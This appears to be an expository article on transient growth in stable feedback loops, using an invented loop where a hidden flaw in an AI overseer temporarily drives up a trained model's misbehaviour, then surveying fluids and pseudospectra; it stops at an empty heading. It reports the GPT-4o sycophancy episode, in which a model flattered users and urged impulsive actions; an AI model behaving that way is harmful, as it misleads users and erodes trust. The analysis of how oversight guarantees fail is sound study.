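# Transient amplification in AI feedback loops and the limits of long-run stability arguments

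## Feedback loops, fixed points and growth before decay

Transient growth is a temporary increase in the size of a deviation from equilibrium in a system where every deviation eventually decays. After a disturbance, such a system may move much further from equilibrium before returning to it. This can happen even in a linear system with two variables. *A Radial and Tangential Framework for Studying Transient Reactivity in Two-Dimensional Systems* (Broda, Haslam-Hyde and Zeeman, 2025) gives an example in which a disturbance grows to about 1.67 times its original size before decaying.

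Engineers, ecologists and students of fluid flow have known about transient amplification for decades. It matters for artificial intelligence because several arguments in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, depend on the claim that some repeated process settles down, for example that rounds of training converge, or that a system that has drifted a little returns to good behaviour by itself. These claims concern the eventual outcome, and a system can behave badly for some time before reaching a good one.

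### Loops and their fixed points

A feedback loop is a process whose output in one round becomes part of its input in the next. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with the loop's rule, determines what happens in the next round. For a thermostat, the state might be the room temperature and the heater setting. Retraining is a common feedback loop in machine learning. For example, a video platform trains a model to predict how long people will watch each video, displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, and then trains the next model on viewing data that the earlier predictions helped to produce.

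Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reduces this loop to a line of arithmetic. Suppose that watch time depends 10% on the quality of a video, q, and 90% on the current prediction, p, which determined how prominently the platform displayed it. (Hardt uses the same split for clicks.) A model that fits the resulting data will then predict

p(next) = 0.1q + 0.9p.

A fixed point, or equilibrium, is a state that the loop maps to itself. Here the fixed point is p = q, because retraining does not change predictions that already match quality. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, similarly describe stable models as "fixed points of repeated retraining". Retraining on the data that follow the deployment of such a model produces the same model.

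A feedback loop may have no fixed point. Farina and Perdomo give the example of medicine, where physicians may treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. A high prediction can then lead to treatment that makes the prediction false. The next model, fitted to the healthier patients, predicts a low risk, so the treatment stops and the risk returns.

### What happens near a fixed point

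Most stability arguments concern small deviations from a fixed point. In the watch-time loop the deviation is p − q, and each round multiplies it by 0.9. Seven rounds roughly halve it and 22 cut it to a tenth.

When the state consists of several numbers, a matrix takes the place of the factor 0.9. Write F for the rule of the loop, x* for the fixed point and d for a small deviation from it. If F is smooth, then

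F(x* + d) ≈ x* + Md,

where the entries of the matrix M are the rates at which each output responds to each input. This is the linear approximation. One round turns d into roughly Md, and t rounds turn it into roughly Mᵗd. The approximation is trustworthy only while the deviation stays small, which is worth remembering when the deviation may grow.

For most matrices M, some patterns of deviation change in size but not in shape when M is applied. The eigenvalue of such a pattern is the factor by which it shrinks or grows per round. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.8 loses a fifth of its size each round, and one with eigenvalue 1.1 gains a tenth. Hardt shows that in a linear loop with finitely many variables, every deviation eventually vanishes exactly when all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute size. Hardt's theorem also contains a stricter condition, which limits how far the matrix can stretch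 any deviation in a single round and so ensures that every deviation shrinks at every round. The eigenvalue condition alone does not ensure this, because most deviations are mixtures of patterns. In a non-normal matrix, one whose patterns are not perpendicular, the patterns in a mixture can cancel at first and stop cancelling as they fade, so the deviation can grow before it vanishes.

A fixed point is asymptotically stable if deviations that start small enough stay small and vanish in the long run. This definition allows deviations to grow by any fixed factor before they shrink. For example, if a loop can magnify a deviation fourfold, the deviation will stay below 0.01 as long as it starts below 0.0025. A loop that magnifies deviations a thousandfold can also meet the definition, but its deviations must start below 0.00001 to stay within the same limit.

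The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to it. Complexity Explorer's *basin of attraction* entry compares it to a drainage basin, in which all the surface water runs to the lowest point. The water doesn't have to get steadily closer to that point, since a stream can flow away from a lake for miles before it bends back. According to the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a starting point belongs to the basin if, for every neighbourhood of the attracting set, there is some round n₀ from which the state remains inside that neighbourhood. This definition doesn't restrict the state before round n₀, so the state can also move away from the attracting set before it converges.

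### Reward models, human feedback and AI overseers

The feedback loops that matter for alignment mostly involve training by reward. In reinforcement learning, a system produces responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. When no simple formula can do the scoring, a reward model does it. The reward model is usually a language model, which developers train on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that it gives the preferred response the higher score. In the version that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) presents as standard, the predicted probability that people prefer one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of about 73%.

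In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and they then train the language model against the reward model. The cycle can repeat, since *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that developers can refine the reward model with the updated language model and further human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning the environment that provides the learning signal is fixed, whereas developers have to learn a reward model from human preferences. When the cycle repeats, both the reward model and the language model change, so the state of the loop includes both.

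An AI overseer is an AI system that judges or supervises another, in place of a person or alongside one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI system gives feedback based on written principles, as evidence that such feedback can partly replace continuous human judgement. The overseer may well be weaker than the system it supervises. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), much of the research on that problem uses oversight to produce training signals. An error in the overseer can therefore pass into the model it trains.

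### A hidden flaw and the misbehaviour it causes

Consider an invented loop with two variables. Let h be the size of a hidden flaw in an AI overseer, say a tendency to reward confident answers whether or not they are right. Let b be the amount of visible misbehaviour in the model that the overseer trains. Each round the developers audit the overseer and remove a fifth of the flaw. Each round training also removes a fifth of the existing misbehaviour, while the remaining flaw puts new misbehaviour in:

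h(next) = 0.8h

b(next) = 0.8b + 2h

The fixed point is h = 0, b = 0. Both eigenvalues are 0.8, so the loop converges to that point from any starting point, and its basin of attraction is the whole plane. By the usual test, the loop is as safe as one in which the two variables don't affect each other.

In this example, the loop starts with a flaw of size 1 (h = 1) and a model that behaves perfectly (b = 0). The table splits the misbehaviour at each round into what remains from the previous round and what the flaw has just added (figures are rounded).

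| Round | Hidden flaw h | Surviving misbehaviour | New misbehaviour | Total b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 2.56 | 1.28 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 3.07 | 1.02 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.28 | 0.82 | 4.10 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 3.28 | 0.66 | 3.93 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2.42 | 0.27 | 2.68 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 1.06 | 0.07 | 1.13 |
| 17 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

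Misbehaviour rises for four rounds, even though the flaw that causes it shrinks in every round. It rises whenever the flaw adds more (2h) than training removes (0.2b). At round 4 the two amounts are exactly equal, which is why 4.10 appears twice, and after that training removes more than the flaw adds. After n rounds, b = 2n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which grows at first because of the factor n but eventually shrinks because of the power of 0.8.

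The starting point matters as much as the rule. From h = 0 and b = 1, a disturbance of the same size, misbehaviour falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on towards zero. Someone who tested only the model's behaviour before the first round would prefer the other start, because misbehaviour there begins at zero, even though it is about to rise.

The growth doesn't depend on the two eigenvalues being equal, which only keeps the arithmetic simple. If the flaw shrank to 0.7 of its size each round, the eigenvalues would be 0.8 and 0.7, and misbehaviour would run 2, 3, 3.38, 3.39, 3.19. The growth comes from the coupling, the factor of 2 in the second equation. Doubling it doubles every value of b and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette, 2026) analyses a similar pair of variables in continuous time,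 where a negative eigenvalue means decay. The eigenvalues there are −1 and −2 whatever the strength α of the coupling, and a unit disturbance in the second variable drives the first to a peak of α/4.

The height of the peak depends on the units. If misbehaviour were counted in units ten times as large, the coupling would be 0.2 and the peak 0.41, and a flaw of 1 would seem to have had only a modest effect. The level b = 1 therefore needs a meaning from outside the mathematics. Here it stands for the most misbehaviour that the developer would accept in a released model, so the model is unacceptable from round 1 to round 16. Changing the units cannot change the fact that the flaw affects the misbehaviour but not the reverse. For that reason, Fruchart and Vitelli (2026) class this one-way case as the strongest in *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, a review of systems in which A affects B differently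 from the way B affects A.

All the numbers in the loop are illustrative. No published measurement of an overseer supports the 0.8 or the 2, and the literature on transient growth does not appear to address alignment arguments. The loop shows that a system can go through a long bad stretch and still converge. How often real training loops behave this way is an empirical question.

### Does the middle of the path matter?

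Guarantees that cover only the end state of a feedback loop, and not the path to it, are easy to find in the theory of repeated training. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), a statistical study of language models that learn partly from their own output, uses the term "iterative improvement" when the risk, a measure of how badly the model fits, ends up no higher than it began (R∞ ≤ R₀). Misbehaviour in the loop above would meet a criterion of this form, since b starts and ends at 0. It would still do so with a coupling of 2,000 instead of 2, even though b would then peak at about 4,100.

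Whether this is a defect depends on what the intermediate models do. If a developer runs every round in private, releases only the last model, and uses the earlier ones for nothing important, the peak harms nobody and a guarantee about the final model is the right one to ask for. But the peak can harm people if the developer releases a model in each round. Retraining on user data requires these releases, because the data for the next round come from people's use of the current model.

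Rounds are also slow when the loop runs through released models. Farina and Perdomo observe that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At 24 deployments a year, the example loop's sixteen rounds of misbehaviour above the acceptable level would last eight months. Language models have sometimes been updated less often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. At that rate, misbehaviour in the example loop would peak at round five, after about a year, and stay above the acceptable level for more than three years. The long-run limit is then of little use, since the developer may well have replaced the model or the training method before the loop gets near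 it.

The same document describes what can go wrong between one update and the next. In April 2025 OpenAI made several changes to GPT-4o's training at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users had generally looked good. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

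The release began on April 24, and the full rollback began on April 28 and took around a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This was not transient growth in the strict sense, because the model did not recover through further rounds of the same process; people noticed the problem and restored an earlier version. But it began as the example loop does, with a fault in the source of reward that became bad behaviour in the model, and that behaviour reached the public within a single round. The developers could undo it quickly because the misbehaviour was obvious and the old model was still available.

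## How a stable linear system can amplify a disturbance

The mechanism behind transient growth is easiest to follow in continuous time, where a matrix turns the current deviation into its rate of change. A pattern of deviation with eigenvalue λ then changes as e^(λt), so it decays whenever λ is negative. Consider two variables:

x′ = −x + 10y

y′ = −2y

This is the pair that Saiprasad and colleagues analyse, with the coupling α set to 10. Its matrix has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −2) and eigenvalues −1 and −2. As in the example loop, a hidden variable (y) drives a visible one (x).

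### Two decaying parts that cancel

Two patterns keep their shape as they decay. The pattern (1, 0), which is x alone, decays as e⁻ᵗ, and (−10, 1) decays as e⁻²ᵗ. Drawn as lines through the origin, they are less than 6 degrees apart.

Now suppose a disturbance sets y to 1 and leaves x at 0. As a mixture of the two patterns, this is

(0, 1) = 10 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−10, 1).

The disturbance has size 1, but each of the two parts has a size of about 10. At the start their x-values, 10 and −10, cancel exactly. They stop cancelling because the second part fades faster:

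x = 10e⁻ᵗ − 10e⁻²ᵗ.

At t = 0.69 the slow part has fallen from 10 to 5 and the fast part has shrunk from −10 to −2.5, so x reaches its peak of 2.5. Afterwards little of the fast part remains, and x follows the slow part down to zero. Neither part ever grows in size; x rises at first only because the fast part shrinks more quickly than the slow part it cancels. In the general case, according to the University of Oxford's *Pseudospectra Introduction*, the coefficients of such a mixture may be huge relative to the disturbance, and the changing pattern of cancellation can then matter more than the individual eigenvalues.

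The peak therefore depends on how nearly parallel the patterns are and how unequally they decay. *Transient Instability and Patterns of Reactivity in Diffusive-Chemotaxis Soil Carbon Dynamics* (Diele, Krause and colleagues, 2025) measures parallelism with a number δ that is 1 for perpendicular patterns and 0 for parallel ones. It estimates the peak by dividing the largest gap between the two exponentials by δ. Here the gap is 0.25 and δ is 0.0995, so the estimated peak is 2.51.

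The example loop is an extreme case, because both its eigenvalues are 0.8 and its two patterns have merged into one. In the variant where the flaw shrinks to 0.7 of its size each round, the patterns are less than 3 degrees apart, and misbehaviour after n rounds is 20 × (0.8ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ). As the flaw's shrink factor rises from 0.7 towards 0.8, the patterns move closer together, the coefficient 20 grows without limit, and the difference in brackets shrinks towards zero. Their product approaches 2n × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, which is the misbehaviour in the example loop.

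None of this can happen when the patterns are perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared size of a deviation is then the sum of the squared sizes of its parts, so if every part shrinks, the total does too. Matrices with perpendicular patterns are called normal. According to lecture notes from the University of Vermont, a real matrix M is normal exactly when MMᵀ = MᵀM, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged, so we can test for normality without finding the patterns. Every symmetric matrix passes this test, and every matrix that lacks a full set of patterns, such as the example loop's, fails it.

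A matrix can be normal even when influence runs only one way. Asllani and Carletti (2017), in *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems*, compare two networks in which individuals move from site to site while a fixed share of them disappears at every site. When the sites form a one-way ring, the matrix is normal and a disturbance decays steadily. When one link is removed, individuals pile up at the site they can no longer leave. If they move much faster than they disappear, the disturbance there grows before it decays.

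### How fast growth can begin

Reactivity is the fastest possible initial growth rate of a deviation. Broda and colleagues credit the term to the ecologists Neubert and Caswell; other fields call the same number the numerical abscissa. It follows from the matrix in a few steps. Write A for the matrix and d for the deviation, so that d′ = Ad. The squared size of d is dᵀd, and its rate of change is

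dᵀAd + dᵀAᵀd = 2dᵀHd, where H = (A + Aᵀ)/2.

The relative growth rate of the disturbance's size is dᵀHd / dᵀd, where H is the symmetric part of A. Because H is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors, so this ratio is a weighted average of its eigenvalues. The average is highest when all the weight is on the largest eigenvalue, which is therefore the reactivity.

For the matrix above, H has rows (−1, 5) and (5, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1.5 ± √25.25, or 3.52 and −6.52. Some deviation therefore initially grows at a rate of 3.52, even though both eigenvalues of A are negative.

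Diele and colleagues point out that a non-normal matrix need not be reactive. If the coupling were 2 instead of 10, the patterns would still not be perpendicular, but both eigenvalues of H would be negative and no deviation would ever grow. Growth requires a coupling above about 2.83.

Reactivity also does not determine the peak. Multiplying every entry of A by 100 raises the reactivity to 352, but the peak stays at 2.5 because the system goes through the same states, only a hundred times faster. Broda and colleagues prove that the reactivity of a stable two-variable system can be arbitrarily large even when its patterns are fixed, although the fixed patterns still limit the peak. The size of the transient growth therefore cannot in general be proportional to the numerical abscissa, although Asllani and Carletti write that it is.

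Reactivity gives an upper bound on amplification, since no deviation can grow faster than e^(3.52t). But this bound keeps rising and soon becomes too loose to be useful, reaching 10 by t = 0.66. For systems with two variables, Broda and colleagues give a tighter bound, which limits the peak for this matrix to 3.35.

In a loop that moves in rounds, the counterpart of reactivity is the largest factor by which one round can stretch a deviation. This factor is the matrix's largest singular value, which is 2.28 for the example loop. Verdy and Caswell (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of reactive ecological dynamics*, take its logarithm, here 0.82, so that a positive number means growth whether time is continuous or moves in rounds. The factor would fall below 1, and every deviation would shrink in every round, only if the example loop's coupling were below 0.36 instead of 2.

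### The worst starting disturbance

The singular value decomposition finds the starting disturbance that a system amplifies most. Any matrix, however non-normal, rotates or reflects a disturbance, stretches or shrinks it along perpendicular axes, then rotates or reflects it again. The stretching factors are the singular values. In two dimensions, the disturbances of size 1 form a circle, which the matrix turns into an ellipse. The ellipse's longest radius equals the largest singular value, and the most amplified disturbance is the point on the circle that the matrix moves to the end of that radius.

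To find the worst disturbance for a later time, one decomposes the matrix that carries the state all the way to that time. After t rounds this is Mᵗ, where M is the matrix of the loop. Verdy and Caswell call its largest singular value, plotted against time, the amplification envelope. The worst start generally changes along the envelope:

| Rounds ahead | Largest amplification | Worst start: hidden flaw h | Worst start: misbehaviour b |
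|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4.14 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The disturbance that grows most over four rounds starts as almost entirely hidden flaw and ends as almost entirely misbehaviour. The perpendicular disturbance, which is nearly all misbehaviour with a slight flaw of the opposite sign, shrinks to 0.04 of its original size over the same period. These figures, like the height of the peak, depend on the units.

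In the continuous system, a disturbance's initial growth rate is a poor guide to how large it will become. The disturbance (0.74, 0.67) grows fastest at first, but its size peaks at about 2.08, while (0.20, 0.98) has the highest peak, reaching 2.56 at t = 0.66. The disturbance (0, 1) initially shrinks at a rate of 2 and falls to 0.98 before growing to 2.5, so someone who measured it only briefly would class it as harmless.

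Random testing has a similar weakness when there are many variables. If one direction out of n is dangerous, a random disturbance of size 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√n along it, or 0.01 when n is 10,000. A tester could therefore try many random disturbances and see little growth.

### A small feedback that destroys stability

Suppose now that misbehaviour in the example loop has a slight effect on the flaw, perhaps because the developers train each new overseer partly on text that the model wrote. With ε for the strength of this feedback, the loop becomes

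h(next) = 0.8h + εb

b(next) = 0.8b + 2h

and its eigenvalues become 0.8 ± √(2ε). The square root makes even a tiny ε matter. At ε = 0.02 it equals 0.2, and the larger eigenvalue reaches 1. The table gives misbehaviour from the usual start, a flaw of 1 and no misbehaviour.

| Feedback ε | Larger eigenvalue | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 4.10 | 2.68 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
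| 0.01 | 0.94 | 3.20 | 4.22 | 3.76 | 2.11 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 3.20 | 4.35 | 4.97 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.03 | 1.04 | 3.20 | 4.48 | 6.33 | 9.84 | 23.7 |

At a feedback of 0.02, the loop no longer returns to its fixed point, and at any higher value it diverges. A feedback of 0.01 leaves the loop stable but keeps misbehaviour above the acceptable level of 1 for 32 rounds instead of 16.

The threshold is low because the loop strongly amplifies in the other direction, from the flaw to misbehaviour. If the flaw were held at 1, it would add 2 units of misbehaviour each round, and misbehaviour would settle at 10, where the fifth that training removes is also 2 units. Misbehaviour of 10 would add 10ε to the flaw each round, enough to hold the flaw at 50ε. When ε is 0.02, 50ε equals 1, so the flaw and the misbehaviour sustain each other. Without the coupling of 2, a feedback of 0.02 would leave both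 eigenvalues at 0.8.

Pseudospectra extend this calculation to every possible small change. The ε-pseudospectrum of a matrix is the set of all eigenvalues it could have after a change of size at most ε, where the size of a change is its largest singular value. The University of Oxford page notes that for a normal matrix, this set consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues. A normal loop with both eigenvalues at 0.8 could therefore become unstable only through a change of at least 0.2. The smallest change that makes the example loop unstable is 0.0198, so feedback from misbehaviour to flaw destabilises it at nearly the smallest size that any change could.

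This fragility makes stability harder to verify. A developer who knew each entry of the example loop's matrix only to within 0.02 could not tell whether the loop converged, even though the estimated eigenvalues would be well below 1. In severe cases, rounding errors alone are enough to make the calculated eigenvalues unreliable. *Estimation of the linear transient growth of perturbations of cellular flames* notes that some directly calculated eigenvalues of its matrices may have nothing in common with the true ones.

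### The Kreiss constant and its two bounds

The Kreiss constant turns this sensitivity into an estimate of transient growth. For a loop that moves in rounds, let ρ(ε) be the largest absolute value in the ε-pseudospectrum. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, gives the definition

K = the largest value of (ρ(ε) − 1)/ε over all ε > 0.

The Kreiss constant K is the largest ratio between how far a change to the matrix can push an eigenvalue past the limit of stability and the size of that change. In the example loop, the ratio is largest for a change of about 0.083, which can push an eigenvalue to 1.22, so K is 2.60. In continuous time the limit of stability is zero, so K is the largest value of α(ε)/ε, where α(ε) is the largest real part in the ε-pseudospectrum. A stable normal matrix has K = 1, the lowest possible value.

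By the Kreiss matrix theorem, in a system with n variables,

K ≤ largest amplification ≤ e × n × K,

where e is 2.718… and the largest amplification is taken over all times and all starting disturbances. The same two bounds hold in continuous time. The table compares them with the actual peaks.

| System | Lower bound, K | Actual largest amplification | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example loop | 2.60 | 4.14 | 14.1 |
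| Continuous system | 1.87 | 2.56 | 10.1 |

The lower bound has a short proof, which Trefethen (2005) sketches in the slides of a talk. It uses a second definition of K, as the largest value of (|z| − 1) × ‖(zI − M)⁻¹‖ over all complex numbers z with |z| > 1. Here I is the matrix that leaves every state unchanged, and the double bars stand for the largest singular value. The inverse matrix is a sum over all rounds:

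(zI − M)⁻¹ = I/z + M/z² + M²/z³ + …

If no power of M stretches any deviation by more than a factor of P, the sum has size at most P/|z| + P/|z|² + P/|z|³ + … = P/(|z| − 1). So P is at least (|z| − 1) × ‖(zI − M)⁻¹‖ for every such z, and therefore at least K.

A large K thus means that some disturbance grows at least K-fold at some moment. It doesn't show which disturbance grows, and Trefethen notes that such bounds give no information about time scales, so a tenfold amplification could come after three rounds or three thousand. Checking only one size of change, ε, may also miss most of the growth. For a 50-by-50 test matrix, Trefethen's pseudospectra guarantee at least 18.5-fold growth when ε is 0.01, 102-fold when it is 0.001 and 417-fold when it is 0.0001. *Fast Interpolation-based Globality Certificates for Computing Kreiss Constants* (2019) quotes a warning that the most relevant ε is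 generally difficult to guess in advance.

The upper bound grows with n, so it is weak for large systems. With two variables, it leaves a fairly narrow range for the largest amplification, but with 1,000 variables and K = 2, the range is 2 to about 5,400. Mathematicians have already done most of the possible tightening. Kreiss's original upper bound of 1962 was far looser, and Mitchell counts at least nine separate improvements before Spijker proved the present form in 1991. No constant smaller than e can work for every matrix, because LeVeque and Trefethen constructed matrices whose growth gets ever closer to e × n × K as n increases.

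In those matrices K increases with n, but growth can be large even when K stays close to 1. *Operators with small Kreiss constants* (Chalmoukis, Tsikalas and Yakubovich, 2025) proves that for any upper limit on K above 1, however close to 1, the worst possible growth increases without bound as variables are added, and faster than any fixed power of the logarithm of n. A small Kreiss constant is therefore good evidence of mild growth in a model with a few variables, but weak evidence in one with millions. Engineers can still use it as a design target, since *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) shows that they can choose feedback that lowers it.

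### Noise that keeps arriving

So far, this section has considered only one-time disturbances. Real systems face new disturbances before they have recovered from earlier ones, as Verdy and Caswell stress for ecosystems, and a non-normal system amplifies each one.

Suppose that every round adds a small random error to the hidden flaw in the example loop, equally likely to raise or lower it, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The flaw then fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.17. Misbehaviour fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1.19, because each error sets off its own transient and the transients overlap. If the errors are normally distributed, misbehaviour exceeds the acceptable level of 1 in about a fifth of all rounds, indefinitely. If the same errors were added directly to misbehaviour instead, its standard deviation would be only 0.17, even though the eigenvalues are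 0.8 in both cases.

Errors that all push in the same direction do more damage. If each round adds exactly 0.1 to the flaw, the loop still converges, but its fixed point moves to a flaw of 0.5 and misbehaviour of 5, which is unacceptable.

Fruchart and Vitelli link non-normal amplification to greater sensitivity to noise in general, and this effect has been measured in lasers. Random fluctuations give laser light a small spread of frequencies. Trefethen reports that in certain high-powered lasers, whose mirrors make the governing equations far from normal, the spread may be thousands of times greater than the standard formula predicts. The correction to the formula, called the Petermann factor, is the square of a number that measures how sensitive the leading eigenvalue is to small changes.

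### Oscillation, delay, chaos and instability

Several other processes can also take a system away from its equilibrium, and they call for different remedies.

An oscillating system circles its fixed point, so a single variable can rise while the deviation as a whole shrinks. The matrix with rows (−1, −10) and (10, −1) is normal. When the system starts at (1, 0), its second variable climbs from 0 to 0.86, but the size of the deviation falls as e⁻ᵗ throughout. To establish transient growth, one must therefore measure the whole state, or at least decide in advance which variable matters. Oscillation and transient growth can also occur together. In a predator–prey model that Verdy and Caswell analyse, the amplification envelope itself fluctuates because the populations oscillate as they recover.

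Delay causes overshoot when a correction responds to old information. Suppose a controller removes half of the current error each round. The error falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and never changes sign. If the controller instead subtracts half of the error it measured one round earlier, the error runs 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.13. It passes the target because the controller is still correcting an error that no longer exists. Fresher measurements prevent this kind of overshoot, but they would not change the example loop, where every update already uses current values.

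In a chaotic system, two almost identical states drift apart until they are no more alike than two states picked at random, which makes long-range prediction impossible. A linear system with finitely many variables cannot be chaotic. In transient growth, the two states also separate at first, but they eventually converge to the same state, and the matrix determines the whole course.

True instability is the hardest to distinguish from transient amplification because the two can look the same in the early rounds. With no feedback, misbehaviour in the example loop is 2, 3.2 and 3.84 in the first three rounds. With a feedback of 0.03, which makes the loop diverge, it is 2, 3.2 and 3.96. An observer with ordinary measurement error could not tell which loop would recover.

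When the matrix changes over time, even knowing its eigenvalues exactly at every moment is not enough to tell whether the system is stable. Suppose the flaw and the misbehaviour swap roles in every second round of the example loop. Each round's matrix still has both eigenvalues at 0.8, but a deviation can grow by a factor of 5.2 every two rounds. Broda and colleagues analyse a continuous version, in which a stable matrix rotates at a steady speed. If the matrix and the state rotate at the same rate, the state stays in the directions in which deviations grow. In one of their examples, deviations would decay as e^(−1.5t) if the matrix were frozen at any moment, but they grow indefinitely as eᵗ when it rotates.

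## Transient growth in fluids, ecosystems and controllers

Water moves smoothly through a pipe at low speed and becomes turbulent at high speed, yet no eigenvalue becomes unstable as the speed rises. For more than a century, researchers tried to predict the change by looking for such an eigenvalue. The search for another explanation led to much of the modern theory of transient growth.

### Stable flows that become turbulent

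The Reynolds number R is a flow's speed times its width, divided by the viscosity of the fluid. Osborne Reynolds showed in 1883 that smooth, or laminar, flow in a pipe breaks down when R is high enough. Yet in numerical studies, every sufficiently small disturbance of laminar pipe flow eventually decays, whatever R is. *Linear stability of pipe Poiseuille flow at high Reynolds number regime* (2019) proves this for high R.

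The same conflict arises in two simpler flows between flat plates. In plane Couette flow one plate slides past the other, and in channel flow pressure pushes fluid between fixed plates. *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues, 1993) calculates how much the linear equations can amplify a disturbance of these two flows, and *Spectra and pseudospectra for pipe Poiseuille flow* (Trefethen, Trefethen and Schmid, 1999) does the same for pipes.

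| Flow | Eigenvalues predict instability above | Turbulence typically appears from | Largest growth in amplitude | Largest growth where turbulence appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane Couette | never | R ≈ 350 | R/29.1 | 12 |
| Channel | R = 5,772 | R ≈ 1,000 | R/71.5 | 14 |
| Pipe | never | R ≈ 2,000 | R/118 | 17 |

At R = 10,000, a disturbance in a pipe can grow 84.9-fold, peaking when fluid at the centre has travelled about 490 pipe radii. The Kreiss constant gives a lower bound of 55.7 on the largest growth. The last column shows that the three flows become turbulent at similar values of the largest growth. This is only suggestive, because careful experimenters have kept pipe flow laminar beyond R = 100,000, where the largest growth would be about 850.

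Eigenvalues do predict the onset of instability in some other flows, such as a fluid heated from below. Trefethen and colleagues point out that the linear equations for the heated fluid are normal, while those for Couette and channel flow are extremely far from normal.

The amplification factor of about 100,000 in the 1993 paper's abstract describes the response to a weak, continual force, and it grows with R². For channel flow at R = 5,000, it is about 83,000, while a single disturbance grows at most 70-fold. One factor of R comes from transient growth, and the other from the time over which the force's effects accumulate before they decay.

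### How vortices make streaks

The disturbances that grow most begin as weak vortices whose axes point along the flow. Each vortex lifts slow fluid near a wall into the faster fluid further out and carries fast fluid towards the wall. The displaced fluid keeps much of its speed, so it forms long streaks that are slower or faster than their surroundings. A weak vortex can make a strong streak because it moves fluid for a long time before viscosity stops it.

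A two-variable model reproduces the scaling. Let v be the strength of the vortex and s the strength of the streak:

v′ = −v/R

s′ = −s/R + v

If v starts at 1 and s at 0, then s = te^(−t/R), which peaks at R/e when t = R. The peak's height and the time taken to reach it are both proportional to R, as in the full equations. The model is a continuous version of the example loop, with the vortex in place of the hidden flaw and the streak in place of misbehaviour. *The lift-up effect* (2014) illustrates a channel flow in which the energy of the disturbance grows 783-fold, so its amplitude grows 28-fold.

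Researchers overlooked the size of this effect for decades, partly because of Squire's theorem. This theorem about eigenvalues states that if a three-dimensional disturbance pattern is unstable at some R, a two-dimensional one is unstable at a lower R. Many studies therefore considered only two-dimensional disturbances, in which transient growth is far weaker. According to *Dynamics near the subcritical transition of the 3D Couette flow I* (2015), two-dimensional Couette flow stays stable even at high R if the disturbances are smooth enough.

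Slight changes to the equations can also make the laminar flow truly unstable. For channel flow at R = 5,000, a change of size 0.000012 is enough if it turns streaks back into vortices. Such a precise change is unlikely to occur naturally, but in a 20-variable approximation, Trefethen and colleagues found that about 90% of random changes of size 0.001 destabilised the flow.

### From temporary growth to lasting turbulence

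Linear growth always ends in decay, because the streaks do not renew the vortices. Nonlinear terms in the full equations can renew the vortices. These terms are negligible while the disturbance is tiny but become important as it grows.

Trefethen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that combines one-way amplification with a nonlinear term that moves energy between two variables without creating any. Linear growth raises a disturbance of initial size ε to about Rε. Over a time of about R, the nonlinear term then returns roughly R × (Rε)² = R³ε² to the original direction. The disturbance shrinks with each cycle and dies out if this amount is less than ε, but starts each cycle larger than the last if it is more than ε. The threshold is ε ≈ 1/R³, up to a constant factor.

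| R | Largest linear growth | Smallest disturbance that lasts | Total growth of that disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.3 | 0.00042 | about 2,400 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 0.000053 | about 19,000 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.0000066 | about 150,000 |

The total growth in the last column assumes that the disturbance ends at a size of about 1, as it does in the model. Linear growth by a factor of 25 can therefore start a process that magnifies a disturbance 150,000 times, even though the equilibrium remains asymptotically stable. Its basin of attraction has become so narrow in some directions that ordinary disturbances fall outside it. Lord Kelvin suggested something similar in 1887, writing of "limits of stability becoming narrower and narrower the smaller is the viscosity".

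### How much does linear growth explain?

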